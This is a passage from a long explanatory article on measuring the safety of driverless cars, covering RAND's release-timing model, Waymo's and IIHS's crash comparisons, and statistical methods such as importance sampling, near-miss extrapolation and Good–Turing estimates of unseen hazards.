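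The model's user has to supply its assumptions, including how much people will drive, how quickly ordinary cars will become safer, when driverless cars will arrive and how fast they will spread. The user also chooses how safe driverless cars are at first, how much they improve, and whether owners can upgrade the ones they already have.

Kalra and Groves used 500 sets of assumptions to compare releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) reports that early release saved more lives in the long term under every set, and in the near term under most.

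| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than people | Nearly perfect |
| Time until driverless cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Very few of those 1.1 million lives depend on the initial 10% improvement in safety. Over a billion miles, human drivers would cause about 11 deaths and the new cars about 10. Most of the benefit comes later because, under the model's assumptions, the cars will be about 90% safer by 2035 and will have had 15 years to spread.

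The main question is therefore whether cars have to be in wide use to improve. RAND argues that driving software improves mainly through experience on the road, and that small test fleets gather experience slowly. If developers could improve the cars just as fast with test fleets and simulation, waiting would do much less harm. Kalra and Groves considered this and thought it implausible. Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles. RAND disclosed this and stated that he had no influence on the study.

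Kalra and Groves favour releasing driverless cars as soon as they are 10% safer than human drivers, but this policy is also the hardest to check. Showing a 10% improvement takes about 51 billion miles by the formula in Kalra's earlier study, while showing a 90% improvement takes 435 million by the exact calculation. A regulator following the policy would have no practical way of telling cars that were 10% safer from cars that were 10% more dangerous.

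Early release can be justified despite this uncertainty if few cars are involved at first. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year. If driverless cars drove 1% of those miles and were 10% more dangerous than people, they would cause about 33 extra deaths a year. That harm is small if early release brings forward an improvement that saves hundreds of thousands of lives. But if the cars never improved and went on to drive 80% of all miles, they would cause about 2,600 extra deaths every year.

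The 33 people who died in the first year would not be the ones who benefited later. In his reply to Jones, Strigini raised the ethics of moving risk between present and future road users. Passengers in an early driverless car have at least chosen to ride in it, and patients in a drug trial consent to a risk that may mainly help others, but a pedestrian crossing in front of the car has not agreed to the risk.

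Releasing cars that really are 10% safer would also reduce the average risk to present road users, which supports early release, but some people could still be worse off. Koopman and Widen, in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that safety requires avoiding transfers of risk from one group to another, even when the total risk falls. Pedestrians and cyclists made up 21% of US road deaths in 2025. If driverless cars raised pedestrian and cyclist deaths by a quarter and cut all other road deaths by a fifth, total deaths would still fall by about 10%, but more than 1,900 additional pedestrians and cyclists would die each year.

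Switching to a driverless car that is 10% safer than the average driver could also increase the danger to careful drivers and the people around them. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes, which raises the average death rate, so someone who never drinks before driving may already be more than 10% safer than average. The switch would still protect everyone near a habitual drunk driver.

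Kalra thought the right threshold for releasing driverless cars was probably somewhere between slightly better than people and nearly perfect. She did not recommend releasing them as soon as they were better than average, because one crash could provoke a public reaction strong enough to halt the industry, which might lead to more deaths than any other outcome. RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted method for telling whether a particular car had reached whatever threshold regulators set.

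## What driverless cars' record shows so far

Waymo's taxis carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, and they have now driven far enough for their record to be compared with Kalra and Paddock's predictions. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

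The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It publishes the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, which are enough to calculate both totals. For example, if 55 fewer serious crashes is a 94.82% reduction, the company's cars had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

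| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals in the table do not account for uncertainty in the human figures. Three crashes are consistent with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. At the lower average, a fleet would have three or more crashes only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper one it would have three or fewer equally often. Dividing both averages by 58 gives the interval in the first row.

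Waymo uses this exact Poisson method for its crash rates. For the percentage reductions, it uses a binomial method, which also allows for chance variation in the number of human crashes. This makes little difference because human drivers cover far more miles. In Waymo's example, with 34 airbag crashes in 71 million Waymo miles, the interval hardly changed once the human drivers had covered more than 100 million miles.

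Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The intervals account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark, which could shift every row of the table. Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties it serves, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways.

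It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles. A taxi company knows how often its own cars crash, so it needs to compare that with the rate of crashed vehicles. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Kalra and Paddock's human rate of 190 crashes per 100 million miles counts crashes, so a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would look nearly twice as dangerous by comparison.

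Human drivers' crash rates differ widely between cities. Waymo estimates that they have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Rates also vary within a city, so Waymo weights each small area in the benchmark by its share of the taxis' mileage. It can't do the same for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark is too low if the taxis do a larger share of their driving then than other cars do.

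NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The national estimate may not fit these cities. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag crashes or serious injuries. People probably fail to report some of those too, so the published reductions for them may be slightly too small.

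Waymo analyses its own record, which is a reason for caution. The company responds that federal rules require it to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, that anyone can download the data, and that its methods have passed peer review. Mileage is the only essential number it supplies voluntarily, and it would have to overstate its miles more than fivefold to hide an injury rate as high as the benchmark for human drivers.

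### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, made its own comparison with a different method. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, excluding duplicates, events on private land and incidents that were not crashes. That left 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles.

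Many of the reported incidents were trivial, because until June 2025 companies had to report almost any contact. Human drivers often leave much more serious crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They counted the 159 incidents for which their answer was "yes" or "maybe". Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 per million, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

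Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, at 3.6 crashes per million miles compared with 3.48. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in little more than half a million miles, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 13 per million. By June 2026 Waymo had driven far more miles in Austin, and it reported 84% fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark predicts.

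The size of Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark, and the institute's is much lower than Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues give 1.49 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, while Waymo gives 3.77. In San Francisco the figures are 1.27 and 6.71. The institute took whole urban areas, did not weight them by where the taxis drive and did not add unreported crashes. Even against the institute's overall rate, Waymo's current 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 55% lower. That comparison is harsh on Waymo, which has to report minor injuries that many people would never mention to the police.

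Half of the 64 Waymos were empty when they crashed, which lowers the number of injuries without any improvement in driving. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including people outside its car, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. Airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes, so empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the difference.

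The age of other people's cars seems to explain little of the difference between their record and that of Waymo's taxis. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles. The taxis had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than vehicles in general, and 90% fewer than cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

### How many people have died

At least three people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymos. According to Humanoid Liability, a website about legal responsibility for robots, one person died in San Francisco in January 2025 when a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles an hour hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo waiting at a red light.

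In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing to turn into a parking lot. According to the company's federal report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the rider fell into the road, and a passing car hit the rider and drove away. The third death came in August 2026. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported that a car in Dallas hit a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, wrote that the Waymo was not to blame. Waymo's record does not include this death, because it covers five areas other than Dallas and ends in June.

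At the rate Kalra and Paddock use for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo would have needed 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. With two deaths, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 2.3 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 43% chance of two or fewer deaths over the same distance.

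This comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect, because the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, while Waymo's total includes every death in a crash that involved one of its cars. For a closer comparison, human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' study were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes instead of two.

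Even then, the result narrowly misses the usual 5% standard, because a fleet no safer than those drivers would have a 6% chance of two or fewer fatal crashes. A test that allowed two would need 285 million miles, which Waymo has probably passed since June. But a tester would have had to choose how many fatal crashes to allow before seeing any, and would have to decide whether Dallas counts. The institute's human figure also covers all types of vehicle and many roads faster than those where most of Waymo's crashes happened, so six fatal crashes may be too many to expect.

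In all three cases, the published accounts either attribute the crash to someone else or don't indicate that the Waymo caused it. Excluding these deaths would leave Waymo with none on its record, but a fair human benchmark would also have to exclude crashes in which the human driver was not at fault.

Waymo does not run a separate statistical test on fatal crashes. It says that it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, and that it will publish one when its power calculations indicate that it has. It has already published the human benchmarks it intends to use, which makes it harder to pick a flattering comparison later.

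### From fewer injuries to fewer deaths

For now, Waymo includes deaths in its category of serious injury or worse. The company reasons, correctly, that if a change to the cars turned serious injuries into deaths, a count of injuries alone would show an improvement. But the combined category is a poor measure of deaths because most of the crashes in it are nonfatal. Of the 58 serious crashes expected from human drivers, about six would be fatal at the institute's rate. If Waymo had prevented all the nonfatal crashes but none of the fatal ones, the total would still have fallen by about 90%.

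Any conclusion about deaths therefore depends on an assumption about how deaths relate to injuries. Some evidence suggests that deaths should fall at least as much as injuries. In Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, about one in 18 injury crashes is serious, compared with one in 61 of Waymo's own. The company also points out that its cars obey speed limits and are never driven drunk or distracted, which removes leading causes of fatal crashes.

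The types of crash that Waymo avoids are encouraging too.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Front-to-rear crashes have fallen least and now make up almost half of the total, but they tend to be milder. Teoh and colleagues judged only 20% of automated vehicles' front-to-rear crashes worth reporting to the police, compared with 72% of their side-on crashes.

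The deaths so far fit this picture less well. The fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe both meet Waymo's definition of a serious crash, and its figures for individual cities imply two serious crashes in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. So two of Waymo's three serious crashes were probably fatal. Among human drivers, closer to one in ten serious crashes is fatal. At that rate, the chance that at least two of three serious crashes would be fatal is about 3%.

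Three crashes are far too few to establish a new ratio, and a pattern noticed afterwards deserves some suspicion. But this one has a plausible explanation. A car that rarely makes dangerous mistakes will still be in crashes caused by other people's mistakes, and a driver doing 95 miles an hour can kill someone however well the taxi drives. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or a deployed airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The review found only one in which a moving Waymo hit somebody and might plausibly bear some responsibility, when it struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. It relied largely on Waymo's own accounts, but the crash types in the table fit these findings.

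If other people's mistakes cause most of the remaining deaths, deaths could fall by less than serious injuries. Two fatal crashes where six were expected would be consistent with both a true reduction of 96% and a true increase of 21%. The injury data make a large reduction in deaths much more believable than an increase, but they are prior evidence. An assessor who uses them has to defend the assumed link between injuries and deaths, and there are still too few deaths to check it.

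### Roads and crashes outside the comparison

Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) objected that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand. Waymo addresses this by comparing them with people driving in the same places. This makes the comparison fairer but doesn't extend the result to other places. For example, none of the five areas has much snow, so neither the taxis' record nor the benchmark measures safety in snow.

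Even when Waymo's cars and human drivers are compared in the same places, they may also differ in how fast they drive. In the institute's study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo had no crashes on roads with limits above 45, where human drivers had 20% of theirs. Nobody has mileage broken down by speed limit, so these shares do not show which roads are more dangerous for Waymo. But they are a reason not to assume that Waymo would be as safe on fast roads, where a mistake is more likely to kill, as it is on slow ones.

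The clearest gap in the record is on freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively few miles. It intends to report those miles separately when it has enough. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported that the company recalled its cars in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. In November, California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) linked the order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. A system can thus have a very good record on surface streets and still meet a hazard elsewhere that a regulator considers urgent.

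The comparison also omits crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo. In October 2025, a routing error sent a taxi that was not qualified for freeways onto Highway 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Just over two minutes later, an SUV tried to go round it and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

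Waymo had to report this crash to the regulator, but its own rules exclude it from the comparison. The company says police records do not list vehicles that nobody hit, so including such crashes only for Waymo would exaggerate its rate. Excluding them is a fair way to treat both sides alike, but it works less well if driverless cars cause this kind of crash more often than people do. Understanding AI found that stopping in the wrong place was the most common mistake Waymo's cars made.

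### Miles driven by different versions of the software

The arithmetic requires the same unchanged driver for all 271.3 million miles, but Waymo's driving system changed along the way. Waymo's report on the Tempe death lists the software as Version 10 of its fifth-generation system. Another report, which Waymo submitted in July 2026 and Platform Aeronaut reproduced, lists Version 11. A version number may cover many smaller changes, and Waymo also changes the fleet's hardware and the areas it serves.

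Waymo replies that it aims to measure its service's effect on road safety, and that researchers have long grouped different versions of a technology for this purpose. Studies of automatic emergency braking, for example, often combine several manufacturers' systems. The company adds that most of its miles are recent, and that dividing them into groups would reduce statistical power. It uses a separate assessment, which includes simulation, to decide whether a new version is safe to release.

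The reply is a good defence of using the total to measure what the taxis have done so far. But the total does not show whether today's software is safe, because a bad new version may barely affect a long record. Suppose an update made the cars five times as deadly as human drivers. Over the next 10 million miles, they would cause about half a death on average. There would be a 58% chance of no deaths, in which case the overall record would look as good as before.

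More common outcomes can give a warning sooner. Waymo's totals imply three serious crashes through March 2026 and still three through June, so it recorded none in the second quarter. Human drivers would have had about eight in that quarter, and a fleet with the human rate would have much less than a 1% chance of having none. The newest figures may rise, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only after a police report confirms it. Still, a few months of driving can reveal a large change in serious injuries if the company looks at those months separately.

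Deaths accumulate too slowly for the fleet's record to demonstrate a reduction quickly. Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles in each of the first two quarters of 2026, roughly nine times the pace of RAND's hypothetical fleet, which would drive 22 million miles a year. At Waymo's pace, by the earlier exact calculation, demonstrating an 80% reduction in deaths would take nearly three years, counting from zero miles, and demonstrating a 20% reduction would take about 65 years. Waymo is unlikely to leave its software unchanged for three years, and nobody would want it to leave a known fault unfixed just to keep the test consistent.

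Counting miles driven by earlier versions as evidence for a new one would not help much. Under Zhao and colleagues' method, an assessor who was 80% sure of the change would still need 170 million more miles, which would take Waymo ten months to drive. A larger fleet would drive them sooner, but it would also expose more people to a bad update before anyone noticed.

### What other operators' data allow

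Other American companies do not publish the mileage needed for a similar comparison. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that without it, nobody can know how often their vehicles crash. The institute found 64 police-reportable crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars and 41 involving those of Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless operation in 2023. Without Cruise's mileage, these counts don't show which company's cars were safer.

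Crash counts from small fleets would reveal little about safety even if companies disclosed every detail. Understanding AI counted five injury crashes for Zoox and two for May Mobility between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, some of them with a safety driver aboard. Tesla reported none in that period, after two in July, but it removes most of the important details from its public reports. A count of zero means little without the distance driven, and even less if a person was supervising the cars.

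The regulator doesn't require companies to report mileage, but researchers can still compare the kinds of crashes each company has. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that reports to the regulator. Such a comparison can show, for instance, whether intersection crashes make up a smaller share of a company's crashes than of human drivers' crashes. But two fleets could have the same mix of crashes even if one crashed ten times as often as the other.

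The Chinese robotaxi service Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. In early April, the service's cars appeared to shut down all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Crashes that share a cause are not independent, and a fleet may drive a very long way before a failure like this first happens.

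## Simulation and tests concentrated on dangerous cases

Engineers learn little about crashes from most miles of driving because nothing dangerous happens in them. Suppose a car crashes on one trip in a million, and engineers want to estimate that rate by simulating trips. If the true rate is p and they simulate n trips, the standard error of their estimate is about 1/√(np) of the true rate. Reducing the error to 10% of the true rate requires np = 100, which means about 100 crashes in about 100 million trips.

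Running the simulator faster than real time shortens the wait, but the engineers still use nearly all their computing time on uneventful trips. Rare-event sampling, usually done by a method called importance sampling, tests dangerous cases more often than they naturally occur, then weights the results to correct for the difference.

### How weighting corrects for the extra danger

Let P(x) be the probability that situation x comes up in real use, and q(x) its probability in the tests. Testers give each result a weight of

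W(x) = P(x) ÷ q(x)

If testers make a situation 100 times more common in testing than in real use, they give each result from it a weight of 1/100. To estimate the failure rate, they add up the weights of the failed trials and divide by the total number of trials.

Averaged over many repetitions of the test, each situation x in which the system fails contributes q(x) × P(x)/q(x) = P(x) to the estimate. These contributions add up to the true failure rate, so the estimate is unbiased whichever situations the testers favour, provided that q(x) is above zero wherever the system can fail in real use.

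Suppose another vehicle cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the car crashes on 1% of those trips and on no others. Its crash rate is then one in a million trips. If testers stage a cut-in on every simulated trip, crashes become 10,000 times as common, so they give each crash a weight of 1/10,000. In 10,000 trips they will see about 100 crashes. The estimated rate is 100 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 10% of that rate. Without staged cut-ins, the same precision would take about 100 million trips.

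Staging the dangerous case also reduces the number of failure-free runs needed by the same factor. Showing at 95% confidence that this car crashes on fewer than one trip in a million would take 3 million ordinary trips without a crash, but only 300 with a staged cut-in on each.

### A confident estimate that is far too low

The estimate in the example is correct because the car never crashes without a cut-in. Suppose it also hits pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans, on nine trips in a million. The true crash rate is now ten in a million. If the simulated trips never include such pedestrians, the testers will still report one in a million, with a standard error of 10%. Simulating more trips would reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate.

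Including these crashes helps little if they are still very rare in the tests. If they occur on one test trip in a million, the estimate is unbiased again, so its average over many repeated tests is correct. But a test of 10,000 trips has a 99% chance of containing none of these crashes, and the testers will then report about one in a million, as before, which is ten times too low. In the remaining 1% of cases, a single crash with a weight of nine will push the estimate up to about 900 in a million. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

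The standard error does not reflect the missed crashes, because testers calculate it from the same trips that missed them. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guaranteed accuracy for a limited number of samples. But such a guarantee applies only to the situations in the simulator.

### Training other road users to create danger

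Traffic makes it hard to choose a good q. Every simulated vehicle makes a new choice several times a second, and the weight of a trip is the product of the ratios for all these choices. If testers alter many of them, the weights vary enormously and a few trips dominate the estimate. Earlier methods therefore worked mainly for short scenes with few other vehicles. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) extended importance sampling to continuous traffic.

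The simulated drivers behaved like people in large sets of driving recordings from the University of Michigan. Ten times a second, each vehicle could change lanes or choose one of 31 accelerations, with probabilities taken from the recordings. A measure of risk identified the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and its most dangerous manoeuvre, and a neural network set the probability of that manoeuvre. The other vehicles kept their original probabilities, so most of the ratios in the weight were exactly one.

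Feng and colleagues trained the network to make the final estimate as precise as possible. They removed safe moments from the training data because the network learns nothing from them, and they make up almost all of the time in traffic. In their basic experiment, they discarded more than 99.7% of the time steps.

They also showed that when the network generated its own training data, it could not learn about crashes it never provoked. Crashes became more common during training, but the weighted estimate came out too low. Feng and colleagues avoided this by generating the training data with a fixed rule that gave the dangerous manoeuvre a probability of 1%.

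The basic experiment simulated 400 metres of driving on a two-lane highway. Ordinary simulation needed 190 million runs to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence. With the trained traffic, it took 91,000 runs on average, about 2,100 times fewer. Feng and colleagues checked the result against 234 million ordinary runs. The rates of each type of crash, the speeds at impact and the patterns of near misses all matched within the precision of the test.

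At the crash rate they found, the ordinary runs would have contained only about 37 crashes. That is enough to reveal a 50% error in the overall rate, but not a 10% error. Both sets of runs came from the same simulator, so their agreement is good evidence that the weighting works but no evidence that the simulator matches real roads.

The largest speed-ups, more than 100,000-fold, came from tests of a real car driving among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. Feng and colleagues needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while ordinary testing would have needed more than 20 million on each. However, they used a simplified model of traffic, because even the roughly 10,000 laps required with the full model were too many for a university group. The car also received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests did not measure how well it could detect them.

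### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some of the same researchers have since developed the method into a proposed independent safety test. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe the procedure in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) and give the results in *Part II* (2026). They tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, over about 3,500 laps of a simulated town. It crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

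The simulation also exposed faults that the testers were not looking for. In a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes replanned its path around a vehicle that was edging in, then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions, so a fixed set of scenarios could easily have missed it. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

At one crash every 330 miles, Autoware would have 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles of ordinary simulation, so importance sampling was hardly essential. It matters most for a car about as safe as a human driver, or safer.

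*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the first use of two failure-seeking methods on a commercial self-driving truck system. The methods were tested in simulations of a vehicle cutting in on a highway, with errors added to the truck's estimate of its position, and found failures where ordinary random sampling found none. Engineers can fix such failures without knowing how common they are, but a list of failures does not show how often the system would fail.

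Methods for estimating rates have improved too. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate estimates of failure probabilities as low as one in 100,000 in numerical examples. Another technique, subset simulation, breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if another vehicle comes within five metres of the car on one trip in 100, within one metre on one in 100 of those trips, and hits it on one in 100 of those, the crash rate is one in a million trips. Testers can estimate each step to within 10% with about 10,000 trials.

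### Extrapolating from near misses

Researchers can use extreme value theory to estimate crash rates from near misses, which are much more common than crashes. Researchers in fields such as hydrology and finance use it to estimate the chance of events more extreme than any they have recorded.

For each encounter between two vehicles, analysts find the shortest time to collision, which is how long the vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A crash has a time of zero. The analysts select the encounters below a threshold of u seconds and fit a curve to how far below it they fall. According to this curve, the chance that one of these encounters is a crash is

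(1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ measures the spread of the times and ξ the shape of the curve's tail. The method needs no crash records. As *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains, it assumes that the process is smooth enough for the pattern among observed events to continue to unobserved ones.

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, compared crash rates predicted from simulated near misses with police records for five junctions in Leeds, England. They simulated five hours of traffic at each junction with two models of driving. The first model followed fixed rules, and its near misses gave predictions that were zero or statistically invalid. The second had learned from more than 1,000 hours of recorded traffic in 19 countries. Its predictions fell within the 95% confidence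 interval for the real crash rate at all five junctions when the researchers analysed each simulated hour separately and averaged the results, but at only three when they pooled the five hours.

The score of five out of five is weaker evidence than it seems, because the junctions had between one and eight crashes each in three years, which made the intervals very wide. Guessing 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would have given the same score. The published formula also appears to leave out the number of near misses in each simulation period. It multiplies the chance that a single near miss is a crash only by the number of periods in a year.

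The predictions are also very sensitive to the fitted curve. For one junction, the pooled fit had u = 1.4, σ = 0.41 and ξ = −0.28, which gives a predicted rate of about one crash per 70,000 near misses. Raising σ by 10% would make the predicted rate about 50 times higher, while lowering σ by 5% would reduce it to zero.

The learned model also produced crashes, but these were useless for predicting real ones. Three of the junctions had no simulated crashes or too few simulated hours to show any. Another had the equivalent of 47,304 crashes a year, compared with fewer than three in reality. Liu, Prato and Markkula suggest that the training data contained too few crashes for the model to learn how people cause them. Importance sampling depends on simulated crashes, so a simulator that is realistic in ordinary traffic may still be a poor basis for it.

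*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how other researchers have applied extreme value theory to near misses recorded by driverless cars in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The assumption of smoothness is harder to defend when software is driving. A car that usually brakes in time may fail to recognise one pedestrian and not brake at all, without a series of increasingly close calls beforehand.

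### What the simulator has to get right

An estimate from simulation applies to real roads only if the testers know how often each situation occurs there. If dangerous cut-ins happened on one trip in 2,000 instead of one in 10,000, the car in the earlier example would crash five times as often as the testers estimated, and further simulation would not reveal the error. Recording a million real trips would reveal it, because they would contain about 500 dangerous cut-ins instead of 100. But if a situation arises once in a billion trips, measuring its frequency to within 10% takes 100 billion trips, so the testers would again need an impractical amount of real driving.

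The simulated road users must also behave realistically. Liu and colleagues report that human drivers in their simulator crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The simulated drivers crash because they sometimes fail to notice a nearby vehicle. The close match is not a fully independent check, because Liu and colleagues adjusted the probabilities of such errors until the mix of crash types resembled the real one. The figures also describe people driving among other people, who may make different mistakes around a driverless car.

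The simulator gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users in these tests, so it did not have to detect anything. A car that fails to detect pedestrians in low sun could therefore pass. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding simulated sensor data.

Making traffic more dangerous can introduce further errors. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) criticises existing simulations for unrealistic behaviour, motion and event frequencies, and uses records of real crashes to guide its own simulations. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that results are highly misleading when other vehicles create situations without regard to what the tested car could be expected to handle. It also describes a set of 52 scenarios, only four of which were really distinct. The others differed only in objects that did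 not affect how the car should drive.

### Hazards that nobody has seen

Weighting cannot correct for a hazard that is missing from the simulator. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, warned that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". Testers can still estimate how often they will meet something new by using a method named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of an unseen type is

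(number of types seen exactly once) ÷ (total number of observations)

If each observation in turn were treated as the latest, it would be new only if no other observation was of the same type. The share of observations whose type appears only once is therefore a good guide to how often new types arrive.

Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 hazards, and 200 types appear only once. The estimated chance that the next hazard will be of a new type is about 2%. If the cars meet a hazard every 1,000 miles, they will meet a new type about every 50,000 miles. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's bias shrinks in proportion to the number of observations. Its bound on the worst-case error implies a typical error of up to 0.8 percentage points with 10,000 observations. The estimate can therefore distinguish 2% from 10%, but it cannot establish a chance of one in a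 million.

Koopman illustrated why unseen hazards might matter so much with two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Each has completed a billion miles of testing, but one faces 100 kinds of surprise and the other 100,000. The Good–Turing estimate, which Koopman's example did not include, would distinguish the two cars.

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
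| Surprises during testing | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of kinds seen | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Good–Turing chance that the next surprise is a new kind | Almost zero | About 99% |
| Effect of fixing every kind seen | Removes nearly all surprises | One surprise per 1.01 million miles |

The answer depends on how finely testers divide hazards into types. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) studied this in *Blind-Spot Mass*, using recordings of 14 activities from wearable motion sensors. They split the activities into 78 states by sensor tilt and intensity of movement. Using a still finer division, they estimated that about 95% of real use would fall in states with fewer than five examples in the data.

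The same problem arises on roads, because ordinary things can combine in unusual ways. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a portable one. A car should stop at the fixed sign and go when the way is clear, but it should wait at the portable one until the worker turns it round. A log that listed only "person" and "stop sign" would not show what was unusual about either scene.

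Koopman concludes that repeatedly driving a car until it fails and then fixing the fault may never make it safe enough. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that finding enough of the unknown hazards could be too expensive. How far these conclusions apply to real roads depends on how much of the total risk comes from very rare hazards. Koopman's example assumes that nearly all of it does. In Adams's IBM data, by contrast, the rarest faults caused very few of the failures. A car can also handle some unfamiliar hazards safely, for instance by stopping for any large object in its path.

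Koopman thinks driverless taxis will need help from remote human assistants in situations the cars' training did not cover. The assistants can help only if the car detects that it needs them, and Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

### Checking the model instead of counting failures

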